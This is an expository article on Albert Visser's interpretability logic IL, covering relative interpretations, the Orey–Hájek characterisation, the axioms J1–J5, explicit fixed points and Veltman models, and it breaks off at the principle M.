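# Interpretability logic: Albert Visser's system IL and the modal logic of relative interpretability

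## Provability, interpretations and the Orey–Hájek theorem, 1953 to 1983

Interpretability logic is a branch of mathematical logic that extends the modal logic of provability. Provability logic has one operator, □A, for "the theory T proves A". Interpretability logic adds a second, A ▷ B, for "T together with the sentence A interprets T together with the sentence B". To interpret a theory is, roughly, to translate its language so that its axioms become theorems. The Dutch logician Albert Visser gave the subject its standard form at the end of the 1980s with the system IL. This sense of "interpretability" is unrelated to explaining neural networks.

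Much of the mathematics behind ▷ is older than the logic. The general notion of an interpretation dates from 1953, and the Orey–Hájek characterisation, the theorem that makes it manageable for arithmetic, developed over the next quarter-century.

### Provability as a modal operator

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and one induction axiom for each formula φ of its language: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many formulas, so PA has infinitely many axioms.

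Kurt Gödel's coding of syntax represents formulas and proofs as numbers, so arithmetical sentences can be about proofs. *The Interpretability Logic Of All Reasonable Arithmetical Theories* (Joosten and Visser, 2000) describes the most obvious scheme, which lists all finite strings of symbols by length, then alphabetically, and codes each string by its position in the list. A proof is a string, so "p codes a proof in T of the formula with code x" is a relation between two numbers, and a mechanical procedure can check it. □A is the arithmetical sentence that some number p stands in this relation to the code of A. ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A, which means that T does not refute A, so A is consistent with T. If ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ expresses that T is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ that it is consistent.

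Σ1 and Π1 sentences recur throughout the subject. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number has the checkable property P", and a Π1 sentence has the form "every number has P". So □A is Σ1 and a consistency statement is Π1. T proves every true Σ1 sentence, since the witness can be verified by calculation in T. T also proves a formalized version of this fact, σ → □σ, for each Σ1 sentence σ.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later with a theorem: if T proves □A → A, then T already proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives it from three properties of □, where ⊢ means "proves":

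- if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A;
- T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- T ⊢ □A → □□A.

Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ (□B → A). The three properties imply that T ⊢ □B → □A. Suppose T ⊢ □A → A. Then T ⊢ □B → A, which is equivalent to B, so T ⊢ B. Hence T ⊢ □B, and so T ⊢ A. When A is ⊥, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent T does not prove ¬□⊥.

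The axioms of the modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, are all propositional tautologies, the distribution law □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and the formalised version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. Its rules are modus ponens and the step from A to □A. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a modal formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained from it by replacing the propositional letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. For the hard direction, that the axioms are enough, he took a formula that GL does not prove and a finite tree of possible worlds in which it fails, and simulated the tree by sentences of arithmetic.

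Solovay's theorem holds for many theories besides PA, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as both a strength and a weakness. GL is the same for a theory with finitely many axioms as for one that needs infinitely many. The operator ▷ distinguishes the two kinds of theory because of how interpretations work.

### Relative interpretations

Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson gave what was probably the first systematic treatment of interpretations in their book *Undecidable Theories* (1953). Let U and V be first-order theories, and suppose for simplicity that V has only relation symbols. A translation k from the language of V to that of U has two parts. One is a domain formula δ(x) of U, which picks out the objects that are to play the part of V's objects. The other is a map F that assigns to each relation symbol R of V a formula F(R) of U with the same number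 of free variables. The translation φ^k of a formula φ then follows by recursion:

- R(x, y)^k is F(R)(x, y);
- (φ ∧ ψ)^k is φ^k ∧ ψ^k, and likewise for the other connectives;
- (∀x φ)^k is ∀x (δ(x) → φ^k), and (∃x φ)^k is ∃x (δ(x) ∧ φ^k).

The last clause makes the interpretation "relative", since quantifiers now range only over the domain δ. Identity counts as a relation symbol and need not translate to identity. The translation is an interpretation of V in U if U proves φ^k for every axiom φ of V. If so, we write U ▷ V.

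Joosten and Visser illustrate the idea with geometry. In three-dimensional Euclidean space with a fixed point O, "point" can mean a line through O and "line" a plane through O, and a "point" lies on a "line" when the plane contains the line. Any two planes through O share a line through O, so any two of the new "lines" meet and there are no parallels. The construction uses only first-order facts of Euclidean geometry and amounts to an interpretation of two-dimensional elliptic geometry in the Euclidean theory (which needs a constant for O).

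Set theory interprets arithmetic in the same way. In Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), let δ(x) be "x is a finite ordinal". Zero becomes the empty set, the successor of x becomes x ∪ {x}, and addition and multiplication are defined by the usual recursions. ZF proves the translation of every axiom of PA, including each instance of induction. The translation needs the domain formula δ(x) to restrict its quantifiers, because an unrestricted "for all x" in ZF would range over all sets, most of which are not numbers.

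An interpretation converts proofs as well as formulas. If V proved a contradiction, we could translate the proof line by line and insert U's own proof of each translated axiom above it. Because k commutes with the connectives, ⊥^k is ⊥, so the result would be a proof of a contradiction in U. Therefore, if U is consistent, so is V. Logicians value interpretations as relative consistency proofs because the conversion is mechanical and does not depend on the existence of any infinite model. Interpretations are still easier to keep in mind in terms of models. Inside every model of U, the interpretation defines a model of V, always by the same formulas.

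Interpretability logic fixes a base theory T and reads A ▷ B as the arithmetical sentence expressing that T + A interprets T + B. The operator therefore relates sentences rather than theories. It can be nested, as in (A ▷ B) ▷ C, so T must have enough arithmetic to code translations and reason about them. Joosten and Visser concede that this requirement is a substantial restriction, and the geometrical example does not meet it.

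### Building a model inside arithmetic

One general method for producing interpretations comes from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every consistent theory has a model. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays carried out the proof inside arithmetic in 1939 for theories with finitely many axioms, and Hao Wang extended it in 1951 to infinite axiom sets that an algorithm can recognise. Feferman recalls in *My route to arithmetization* that he came to the subject as a draftee in the US Army, when a journal asked him to review Wang's paper and he found its arguments too sketchy. He rebuilt them using Henkin's simpler proof of completeness. The resulting theorem is that if U proves the consistency of V, then U interprets V.

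For every formula φ(x), the Henkin construction adds to the language of V a new constant c and the axiom ∃x φ(x) → φ(c), so that each existential claim has a named witness. It then goes through all sentences of the larger language in the order of their codes, adding each one if it is consistent with the set so far and adding its negation otherwise. The limit is a complete theory V′. The constants serve as the objects of a model. Two constants count as the same object when V′ contains the equation between them, and a relation holds of some constants when V′ contains the corresponding sentence. Membership in V′ is definable in arithmetic, though not by a mechanical test, so these stipulations supply the formulas δ and F. The proof in U uses the premise that V is consistent only to show that the procedure never produces a contradiction.

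*From Tarski to Gödel* (2018) calls this result the Interpretation Existence Lemma and notes that the Orey–Hájek characterisation depends on it. In modal notation, the lemma is ◇A ▷ A, the last of the axioms J1–J5 that define IL.

The lemma's condition, that T + A proves the consistency of T + B, is too strong to be a criterion for interpretability. Every theory interprets itself through the identity translation, but by Gödel's second theorem no consistent theory of the relevant kind proves its own consistency.

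### Reflexive theories

A theory meets the weaker condition, reflexivity, if for each finite set of its axioms, it proves that set consistent. It is essentially reflexive if every extension of it in the same language is also reflexive. Feferman credits Mostowski with proving in 1952 that PA is essentially reflexive. *Indiscernibles and satisfaction classes in arithmetic* (2022) states a more general form of the theorem that also covers PA in richer languages, provided induction extends to all the new formulas.

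The argument uses the full strength of induction. Any finite set of axioms has a maximum logical complexity n. For each fixed n, some formula of arithmetic defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, although no formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. If the axioms led to a contradiction, there would be a proof of ⊥ without detours, whose lines all have bounded complexity. PA can show by induction on the length of such a proof that each line is true, so the proof cannot end in ⊥. Adding an axiom A at most raises n, so the same argument applies.

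For each n, PA proves that its first n axioms are consistent, but it does not prove the single statement that for all n its first n axioms are consistent, because that statement amounts to PA's own consistency. A consistent essentially reflexive theory also cannot be finitely axiomatisable, because one of its finite parts would then be the whole theory, and the theory would prove its own consistency.

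### The Orey–Hájek characterisation

Write Con_n(T + B) for the Π1 sentence that no contradiction follows from B together with the first n axioms of T. Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can recognise, containing enough arithmetic for the constructions above, and essentially reflexive. PA and ZF both qualify. Then these three conditions are equivalent:

1. T + A interprets T + B, that is, A ▷ B.
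2. For every n, T + A proves Con_n(T + B).
3. T + B is Π1-conservative over T + A: every Π1 sentence that T + B proves, T + A proves too.

Steven Orey communicated the central results to Feferman after a 1957 summer institute at Cornell, and Feferman included them in his 1960 paper. In *On interpretability in set theories* (1971), Hájek stated the equivalence of (1) and (2) for ZF. Joosten's *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) brings the proofs together and works out which hypotheses each step needs.

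To show that (1) implies (2), let k be an interpretation of T + B in T + A, and fix n. T + A proves the translations under k of B and the first n axioms of T, and these proofs use only a finite part S of T + A. The statement that S proves these translations is true and Σ1, so T + A proves it. T + A therefore also proves that k would turn any contradiction from B and the first n axioms of T into a contradiction from S. Since T + A is reflexive, it proves that S is consistent, and so it proves Con_n(T + B).

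To derive (1) from (2), we could use the Henkin construction if T + A proved the consistency of T + B. But T + A proves only the instances Con_0, Con_1, Con_2 and so on, each separately. Feferman gets round this by redefining the axiom set. Let V* consist of those axioms φ of T + B for which φ and all the axioms before it are jointly consistent.

T + A proves that V* is consistent. Suppose a proof of a contradiction from V* existed, and let v be the last axiom in the list that it uses. Since v is in V*, the axioms up to v are consistent, so no such proof exists. By the Henkin construction, T + A therefore interprets V*. Let φ be any actual axiom of T + B, say the nth. By (2), T + A proves Con_n(T + B), so it proves that φ belongs to V*, and therefore proves φ's translation. This holds for every axiom, so the interpretation of V* is also an interpretation of T + B.

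When B is A, T + A proves the consistency of V*, an axiom set that is in fact its own. This doesn't violate Gödel's second theorem, because Feferman's general form of the theorem applies to axiom sets with a Σ1 definition, and the definition of V* contains a consistency clause, which is Π1. T + A does not prove that V* and T + B are the same theory. In a nonstandard model of T + A, the list may break off at some infinitely large number, but every genuine axiom comes before the break. Feferman first used the device to show that PA interprets PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent. The device also implies Orey's compactness theorem, by which a reflexive extension of PA interprets a theory with a recursively enumerable axiom set if it interprets each finite part of that theory.

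To show that (2) implies (3), suppose T + B proves the Π1 sentence π. The proof uses only finitely many axioms. Inside T + A, suppose π is false. Then some number is a counterexample, and this can be verified by a calculation from the first few axioms of T. So for a large enough n, the first n axioms of T together with B prove both π and ¬π, which contradicts Con_n(T + B). Hence T + A proves π.

**(3) implies (2).** T + B is reflexive, so it proves Con_n(T + B) for each n. These sentences are Π1, so by (3) T + A proves them too.

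A direct proof that (1) implies (3) also explains why Π1 sentences are relevant. When T has full induction, it can define a map that sends 0 to the interpreted zero and each x + 1 to the interpreted successor of the image of x, and prove by induction that the map is defined everywhere. The original numbers therefore correspond to an initial segment of the interpreted ones, which may extend further. If every interpreted number has a checkable property, then every original number has it. Hájek (1972), in *On interpretability in set theories. II*, used this argument to show that if ZF interprets ZF + π for a Π1 sentence π, then ZF proves π. Logicians also studied conservativity for its own sake during this period. Hájek (1987) traces the first nontrivial example to Georg Kreisel in 1962, and Guaspari (1979), in *Partially conservative extensions of arithmetic*, asked in general when an independent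 sentence of one quantifier class adds no new theorems of another. Condition (3) also underlies Montagna's principle M, the axiom peculiar to the interpretability logic of PA.

The theorem can produce interpretations nobody has written down. Hájek observes that Paul Cohen's independence proof for the continuum hypothesis can be read as showing, for each n, that ZF proves the consistency of the first n axioms of ZF plus the negation of the hypothesis. By the step from (2) to (1), ZF then interprets ZF plus that negation. The theorem also puts the relation in a simpler form. The definition of "U interprets V" has three alternating quantifiers (there is a translation such that for every axiom there is a proof), while condition (2) has two (for every n there is a proof). *Interpretability in PRA* (2020) describes this as a drop from Σ3 to Π2 in the arithmetical hierarchy.

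### Where reflexivity enters, and what fails without it

For arbitrary theories U and V in place of T + A and T + B, the four steps make different demands. Joosten sorts them out in this way:

| Step | Theory that must be reflexive |
|---|---|
| U interprets V ⇒ U proves every Con_n(V) | U |
| U proves every Con_n(V) ⇒ U interprets V | neither |
| U proves every Con_n(V) ⇒ V is Π1-conservative over U | neither |
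| V is Π1-conservative over U ⇒ U proves every Con_n(V) | V |

If T is essentially reflexive, all four are covered for any A and B. Since ▷ is an operator inside arithmetic, it also matters that arithmetic can prove these equivalences. Joosten finds that a weak base theory is enough. For reflexive U, any base theory that proves that exponentiation is total can prove that (1) and (2) are equivalent, at least when the definition of interpretability includes a technical uniformity condition that holds automatically in stronger theories.

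The first step, from (1) to (2), fails when T is finitely axiomatised. T interprets itself, so if (1) implied (2), T would prove Con_n(T) for every n. Once n reaches the number of T's axioms, Con_n(T) is the full consistency of T, which by Gödel's second theorem T cannot prove. The fourth step fails for the same T, because T is trivially Π1-conservative over itself.

Interpretability and Π1-conservativity do not always coincide for finitely axiomatized theories. Hájek's counterexample came from a question he had put to Kreisel in 1969, which was whether Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) must interpret GB + φ whenever ZF interprets ZF + φ. GB adds classes to the sets of ZF and proves exactly the same theorems about sets, but it has finitely many axioms.

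The answer is no, assuming that ZF is ω-consistent (a somewhat stronger condition than consistency). Let W be any set of sentences, each consistent with ZF, that an algorithm can list. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ that ZF proves equivalent to the statement that, for every y, if y witnesses that φ is in W, then the first y axioms of ZF + φ are inconsistent. Suppose φ were in W, with witness m. Then ZF + φ would prove that its first m axioms are inconsistent. But ZF + φ is reflexive, so it also proves that they are consistent. It would therefore be inconsistent, contrary to the choice of W, so φ is not in W.

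ZF nevertheless interprets ZF + φ, because it proves Con_n(ZF + φ) for each n by cases. If φ holds, Con_n(ZF + φ) follows by reflexivity. If φ fails, some y witnesses that φ is in W while the first y axioms of ZF + φ are consistent. ZF proves that no number up to n is such a witness, so y is larger than n, and the first n axioms are consistent too. Now let W be the set of sentences φ for which GB interprets GB + φ. An algorithm can list W by searching for a translation and finitely many proofs. The resulting φ is interpretable over ZF but not over GB.

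Because GB and ZF prove the same theorems about sets, GB + φ is consistent if GB is, and is also Π1-conservative over GB, but GB does not interpret it. For finitely axiomatised theories, interpretability is therefore strictly stronger than relative consistency, and Π1-conservativity does not guarantee it. Π1-conservativity is also not enough when only the interpreting theory is reflexive. Joosten's example uses primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak reflexive theory, and the finitely axiomatised theory IΣ1, which has induction only for Σ1 formulas. IΣ1 is Π1-conservative over primitive recursive arithmetic, but primitive recursive arithmetic does not prove all the restricted consistency statements for IΣ1, so by the first row of the table it does not interpret IΣ1.

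The opposite direction, from interpretations to Π1 sentences, still holds in a weaker form. Defining the map from original to interpreted numbers everywhere required full induction. Without full induction, a theory U that interprets V can still define the map on a cut, an initial segment of U's numbers that is closed under the basic operations but that U does not necessarily prove to contain every number. For every Π1 theorem of V, U then proves the corresponding statement about the numbers in the cut. Pavel Pudlák gave the general construction of this map.

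## The axioms of IL and what follows from them, 1983 to 1991

Much of the theory of interpretations depends on whether the base theory T is reflexive, but some facts hold either way. Whether T is PA or Gödel–Bernays set theory, interpretations compose, and if T + A is consistent and interprets T + B, then T + B is consistent. In the 1980s logicians began to treat such facts as laws of a modal operator.

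### How interpretability became a modal operator

Švejdar (1983), in *Modal analysis of generalized Rosser sentences*, probably published the first version. His main subject was Rosser sentences. A Rosser sentence is equivalent to the statement that for every proof of it there is a smaller proof of its negation. His modal theory Z has signs for comparing proofs by size, and he extended it to a theory ZI by adding a sign and axioms for interpretability. Montagna (1987), in *Provability in finite subtheories of PA and relative interpretability*, started from a limitation of Solovay's theorem, namely that PA's provability predicate alone cannot fully express many important aspects of provability. The Orey–Hájek theorem connects Montagna's two topics by reducing interpretability over PA to the consistency of finite subtheories.

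Albert Visser published his axioms in 1990, but he dates them to around 1986 in his lecture slides *Arithmetical Interpretations* (2021). His system IL omits symbols for comparing proofs and keeps only □ and ▷. In *An overview of Generalised Veltman Semantics*, Joosten, Mas Rovira and colleagues (2020) credit him with the format that logicians still use.

### The axioms J1–J5

IL has all the axioms and rules of GL, applied to formulas that may contain ▷, and five more axiom schemes. The operator ▷ binds more tightly than → but less tightly than ∧ and ∨.

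- J1: □(A → B) → A ▷ B
- J2: (A ▷ B) ∧ (B ▷ C) → A ▷ C
- J3: (A ▷ C) ∧ (B ▷ C) → A ∨ B ▷ C
- J4: A ▷ B → (◇A → ◇B)
- J5: ◇A ▷ A

J1 holds because of the identity translation, which leaves every formula unchanged. If T proves A → B, then T + A proves B and all the axioms of T, so the identity translation interprets T + B in T + A.

J2 holds because interpretations compose. Suppose k interprets T + B in T + A, and m interprets T + C in T + B. To interpret T + C in T + A, we can translate each formula by m and then translate the result by k. The objects of the combined interpretation are the objects in k's domain that satisfy the k-translation of m's domain formula. T must be able to prove that this composition works. A proof in T + B may use many axioms, and the k-translation of each one has its own proof in T + A. To join these proofs into one, T needs a single bound that covers them all.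 Joosten and Visser identify the required principle as Σ1-collection: if every x up to a has some y with a given Σ1 property, then there is a b such that every x up to a has such a y below b.

For J3, suppose k interprets T + C in T + A, and m interprets T + C in T + B. In T + (A ∨ B), define a translation that follows k if A is true and m if A is false. Its domain formula is (A ∧ δ_k(x)) ∨ (¬A ∧ δ_m(x)), and the formulas for the relation symbols follow the same pattern. If A is false, then B is true, so the translated axioms of T + C hold in both cases. Some logicians call J3 Hájek's principle.

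J4 expresses relative consistency, which holds because interpretations translate proofs as well as formulas. Visser notes that J4 becomes redundant if □A is defined as ¬A ▷ ⊥. Under that definition, ◇A means that T + A does not interpret a contradiction. J2 then gives J4 in contraposed form, since A ▷ B and B ▷ ⊥ together imply A ▷ ⊥. IL proves that □A and ¬A ▷ ⊥ are equivalent, so ▷ could be its only modal operator.

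J5 is the Interpretation Existence Lemma, which comes from the Henkin construction. Berarducci (1990), in *The Interpretability Logic of Peano Arithmetic*, calls the lemma the arithmetized completeness theorem. The lemma applies because T + ◇A proves that T + A is consistent. Theories with less induction can carry out a version of the construction on a definable cut.

J5 means that T plus the statement that T + A is consistent can interpret T + A. The formula ◇A → (⊤ ▷ A), which is easily confused with J5, would mean that T alone interprets T + A whenever T + A is consistent. This is false, because PA plus the statement that PA is consistent is a consistent theory that PA does not interpret.

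J3 also has no counterpart on the right of ▷. A ▷ B and A ▷ C do not together imply A ▷ (B ∧ C). Visser's counterexample is an Orey sentence, a sentence O such that PA interprets both PA + O and PA + ¬O. If the two interpretations could be merged, PA would interpret a contradiction and, by J4, would be inconsistent. The two interpretations define different models inside a model of PA, and these cannot in general be combined into one model that satisfies both B and C.

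Given these justifications of J1–J5, IL is sound, meaning that if IL proves a modal formula, then T proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences. De Jongh and Veltman (1990), in *Provability Logics for Relative Interpretability*, credit the soundness proofs to Švejdar, Montagna and Visser.

### Interpreting inconsistency

One of the most useful theorems of IL is A ▷ A ∧ □¬A. It means that T + A interprets a theory in which A is true and T refutes A. Write B for A ∧ □¬A. The derivation has seven lines:

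1. □(□¬A → ¬A) → □¬A, which is Löb's axiom for the formula ¬A.
2. ◇A → ◇B, by contraposition from line 1, since the negation of □¬A → ¬A is A ∧ □¬A.
3. A → B ∨ ◇B. If A and □¬A both hold, then B holds. If A holds and □¬A does not, then ◇A holds, and ◇B follows by line 2.
4. A ▷ B ∨ ◇B, from line 3 by necessitation and J1.
5. B ▷ B by J1, and ◇B ▷ B by J5.
6. B ∨ ◇B ▷ B, from line 5 by J3.
7. A ▷ B, from lines 4 and 6 by J2.

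The proof describes an actual interpretation. Take a model of T + A. If T refutes A according to the model, the model already satisfies A ∧ □¬A, and the interpretation leaves it unchanged. Otherwise T + A is consistent according to the model. Löb's theorem then shows that T + A + □¬A is also consistent, and the Henkin construction builds a model of it.

The converse, A ∧ □¬A ▷ A, follows immediately from J1, so T + A and T + A + □¬A interpret each other. J2 then makes A and A ∧ □¬A interchangeable on either side of ▷. Iwata, Kurahashi and Okawa (2020), in *The fixed point and the Craig interpolation properties for sublogics of IL*, prove both replacement rules in systems weaker than IL.

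If A is ⊤, a sentence that is always true, then □¬A is equivalent to □⊥. The theorem becomes ⊤ ▷ □⊥, which means that T interprets T plus the statement that T is inconsistent. Feferman proved this for PA with his modified axiom set. The modal derivation does not use reflexivity, so it also covers theories with finitely many axioms.

The interpreted model contains an object that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of a contradiction in T". If T is consistent, that object is a nonstandard number, larger than every number one could reach by counting from 0. It does not code a proof that could be written down, so the interpretation does not give a real contradiction in T.

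Applying J4 to ⊤ ▷ □⊥ gives ◇⊤ → ◇□⊥. Since ◇□⊥ is equivalent to ¬□◇⊤, this formalizes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency. Line 1 already used Löb's axiom, from which Gödel's theorem follows directly, so this is not an independent proof. But Feferman's result is stronger than Gödel's. Gödel's theorem shows that T + □⊥ is consistent if T is, and for finitely axiomatized theories relative consistency does not guarantee an interpretation. Feferman's theorem provides an interpretation of T + □⊥ in T, and T proves the translated axioms without assuming its own consistency.

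### Unique and explicit fixed points

The diagonal lemma produces sentences that are equivalent to statements about themselves, but it does not show how to express them without self-reference. For sentences about provability, GL often does. Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, and GL proves that the only solution, up to equivalence, is the consistency statement ¬□⊥. In *Lewisian Fixed Points I*, Litak and Visser (2019) therefore call ¬□⊥ the explicit form of the Gödel sentence. Henkin's sentence satisfies p ↔ □p, and its explicit form is ⊤.

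According to the chronology in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024), Dick de Jongh found proofs in 1974 that GL always has such explicit solutions but did not publish them. Giovanni Sambin published a proof in 1976, and Claudio Bernardi proved the same year that the solutions are unique. De Jongh and Visser extended both results to IL in *Explicit Fixed Points for Interpretability Logic*, a 1989 report published as an article in 1991.

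A formula A(p) is modalised in p if every occurrence of p lies within the scope of □ or ▷. The restriction is necessary, because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p. De Jongh and Visser proved that for each A(p) modalised in p there is a formula F, containing only the other letters of A, such that IL proves F ↔ A(F). They also proved that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

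The uniqueness of fixed points follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves both p ↔ A(p) and q ↔ A(q). By J1 and J2, provably equivalent sentences are interchangeable on either side of ▷. Since p occurs in A(p) only inside modal operators, □(p ↔ q) implies A(p) ↔ A(q), and hence p ↔ q. T therefore proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q), and by Löb's theorem it proves p ↔ q.

To find the solutions, it is enough to consider formulas of the form A(p) ▷ B(p), because the standard argument for GL then extends the result to all modalised formulas. The solution is

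A(⊤) ▷ B(□¬A(⊤)).

The simpler formula A(⊤) ▷ B(⊤) is correct in ILM, the interpretability logic of PA, but not in IL. De Jongh and Veltman remark that one might have guessed it.

The two replacement rules explain the shape of the longer formula. Suppose T proves p ↔ (A(p) ▷ B(p)). On the left of ▷, we may add □¬A(p) to A(p). When □¬A(p) holds, A(p) ▷ B(p) is true by J1, so p is true and we can replace it by ⊤. The left side becomes A(⊤). On the right, we may add □¬B(p) to B(p). When □¬B(p) holds, J4 implies that A(⊤) ▷ B(p) is true only if □¬A(⊤) is, and J1 gives the converse. So p is then equivalent to □¬A(⊤), and the right side becomes B(□¬A(⊤)). A full proof also uses Löb's theorem to show that we can remove the added clauses after the replacements.

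### A worked example

Let p be a sentence that T proves equivalent to ⊤ ▷ ¬p. It is true exactly when T interprets T + ¬p. Here A(p) is ⊤ and B(p) is ¬p, so the solution is ⊤ ▷ ¬□¬⊤, which simplifies to ⊤ ▷ ◇⊤. This sentence, F, expresses that T interprets T plus the statement that T is consistent. To verify that F is a solution, we must derive F ↔ (⊤ ▷ ¬F) in IL.

Suppose first that ⊤ ▷ ¬F. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so by J1 □⊥ implies every formula of the form C ▷ D, including F. By contraposition, ¬F implies ◇⊤, so J1 gives ¬F ▷ ◇⊤. From this and the assumption, J2 gives ⊤ ▷ ◇⊤, which is F.

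Now suppose F. Putting ◇⊤ for A in A ▷ A ∧ □¬A gives ◇⊤ ▷ ◇⊤ ∧ □□⊥, because □¬◇⊤ is equivalent to □□⊥. The formula ◇⊤ ∧ □□⊥ is incompatible with F. By J4, F implies ◇⊤ → ◇◇⊤, so F and ◇⊤ together imply ◇◇⊤, which is the negation of □□⊥. Hence ◇⊤ ∧ □□⊥ implies ¬F, and by J1 it also interprets ¬F. This gives the chain

⊤ ▷ ◇⊤, ◇⊤ ▷ ◇⊤ ∧ □□⊥, ◇⊤ ∧ □□⊥ ▷ ¬F,

and J2 yields ⊤ ▷ ¬F.

If T is consistent, F is false, because T does not interpret T plus the statement that T is consistent. So p is false as well. IL does not prove that F is equivalent to □⊥, but IL with the further principle W does. The simpler formula A(⊤) ▷ B(⊤) would give ⊤ ▷ ⊥ here, which IL proves equivalent to □⊥, so the example also shows why the simpler formula fails in IL.

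### Which axioms the theorem needs

Adding W makes the two formulas equivalent in general, so the de Jongh–Visser construction reduces to the older one of de Jongh and Sambin. This made the newer construction seem more general. Litak and Visser tested this by asking which axioms each construction requires. They found that neither of the resulting logics contains the other, even when the underlying propositional logic is classical.

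Iwata and colleagues instead weakened IL and checked which properties survived. Dropping J5 leaves the conservativity logic CL, which Konstantin Ignatiev introduced to study partial conservativity. CL still has unique fixed points, but some formulas no longer have an explicit one. Neither uniqueness nor the existence of explicit fixed points requires J1, provided J2 is strengthened to (A ▷ B ∨ C) ∧ (B ▷ C) → A ▷ C. Fixed points are not always unique in a system with J1 and J5 but without J2 and J4. Iwata and colleagues show this using the sentence from the worked example. In their three-world model, p ↔ (⊤ ▷ ¬p) and q ↔ (⊤ ▷ ¬q) both hold in the required sense, but p and q differ in truth value.

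Explicit fixed points can also be obtained from uniqueness and Craig interpolation. A logic has the interpolation property if, whenever it proves A → B, there is a formula C containing only letters common to A and B such that it proves A → C and C → B. Carlos Areces, Eva Hoogland and de Jongh proved that IL has it. Craig Smoryński had already observed how to use the property in GL. Write ⊡X for X ∧ □X. Uniqueness can be stated as

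⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ p → (⊡(q ↔ A(q)) → q).

The left side does not contain q and the right side does not contain p, so an interpolant F contains neither. If p solves the equation, p implies F by the first half of the interpolation property. Substituting p for q in the second half shows that F implies p, so F is the explicit solution.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the corresponding fixed-point theorem for GL to programs that read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. A GL formula specifies each program's choice in terms of what PA proves about its opponent's choices. When two such programs meet, their formulas combine into a fixed-point equation, and the theorem guarantees a solution unique up to provable equivalence. One of the programs, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent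 cooperates with it. If p is the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, PA proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem it proves p, and both copies cooperate. There appears to be no research on such programs that uses ▷.

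## Models for IL and the two arithmetical completeness theorems, 1988 to 1990

To show that a formula is not a theorem of IL, we need a model in which every theorem of IL is true and the formula is false. Visser asked for a useful semantics of this kind, and Frank Veltman, who was then working on conditional sentences, found one. De Jongh and Veltman used it to prove completeness theorems for IL and two extensions, ILM and ILP. ILM turned out to be the interpretability logic of Peano arithmetic, and ILP that of theories such as Gödel–Bernays set theory.

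### Veltman models

A model for GL consists of possible worlds and an accessibility relation R, which is transitive and has no infinite chain w0 R w1 R w2 and so on. □A is true at w if A is true at every v with w R v. A Veltman frame adds, for each world w, a relation S_w between the worlds accessible from w, with two conditions:

- S_w is reflexive and transitive.
- If w R u and u R v, then u S_w v.

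A ▷ B is true at w if, for every u such that w R u and A is true at u, there is a v such that u S_w v and B is true at v.

As a heuristic, we can think of the worlds accessible from w as models of T, and read u S_w v as meaning that u contains a definable model that looks like v. J1 holds because S_w is reflexive, and J2 because it is transitive. J4 holds because S_w relates only worlds accessible from w. J5 holds because if ◇A is true at u, then A is true at some v with u R v, and the second condition gives u S_w v. J3 needs no special condition, since the truth definition applies to each u separately.

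### A countermodel with three worlds

In this example, worlds w, v and x satisfy w R v and v R x, so w R x by transitivity. The second condition on frames requires v S_w x. We also add x S_w v, so that S_w relates v and x in both directions. The example needs no propositional letters.

At w, the formula ⊤ ▷ ◇⊤ is true. The worlds accessible from w are v and x. ◇⊤ is true at v, because v R x, and v S_w v. ◇⊤ is false at x, which has no successors, but x S_w v leads back to a world where it is true. □⊥ is false at w, because w has successors. IL therefore does not prove

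(⊤ ▷ ◇⊤) → □⊥,

which expresses that a consistent theory cannot interpret itself plus its own consistency.

Every reasonable arithmetical theory proves this formula, so IL is arithmetically incomplete. IL is too weak to prove it because its axioms allow loops of the form v R x S_w v, which both M and P exclude. Read literally, such a loop means that x is a model of T in the sense of v, and that x contains a model that looks like v again.

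### Completeness and decidability

De Jongh and Veltman proved that if IL does not prove A, then A is false at some world of a finite Veltman model. Such proofs usually take the maximal consistent sets of formulas as worlds. This fails for IL because some infinite sets of formulas are consistent, yet no model makes all their formulas true. De Jongh and Veltman therefore used only formulas from a finite set Φ, which contains ¬A and its subformulas and is closed under the operations the axioms require.

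A second difficulty is that a model may need more than one copy of the same maximal consistent set. Suppose p ▷ (q ∨ r) must be true at a world where p ▷ q and p ▷ r are both false, and Φ allows only one kind of p-world, one kind of q-world and one kind of r-world. A single p-world would need an S-arrow to a q-world or an r-world, which would make p ▷ q or p ▷ r true. With two copies of the p-world, one can have an S-arrow to a q-world but not an r-world, and the other to an r-world but not a q-world.

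De Jongh and Veltman keep track of the copies by labelling them with formulas. A successor of w is C-critical if it contains ¬A and □¬A for every A such that A ▷ C is true at w. Since C ▷ C is always provable, no C-critical successor contains C. If B ▷ C must be false at w, the axioms guarantee a C-critical successor containing B. The construction labels this successor with C and lets S_w lead from it only to C-critical successors with the same label. None of these contains C, so B ▷ C is false at w.

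IL is decidable because it is complete with respect to finite Veltman models. Given a formula A, a program can alternate between listing proofs in IL and checking finite Veltman models for a world where A is false. By completeness, it will eventually find either a proof of A or a model with such a world. The same argument works for ILM and ILP, because a program can also check whether a finite frame satisfies the extra condition for M or P.

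### The principles M and P

M: A ▷ B → (A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C)

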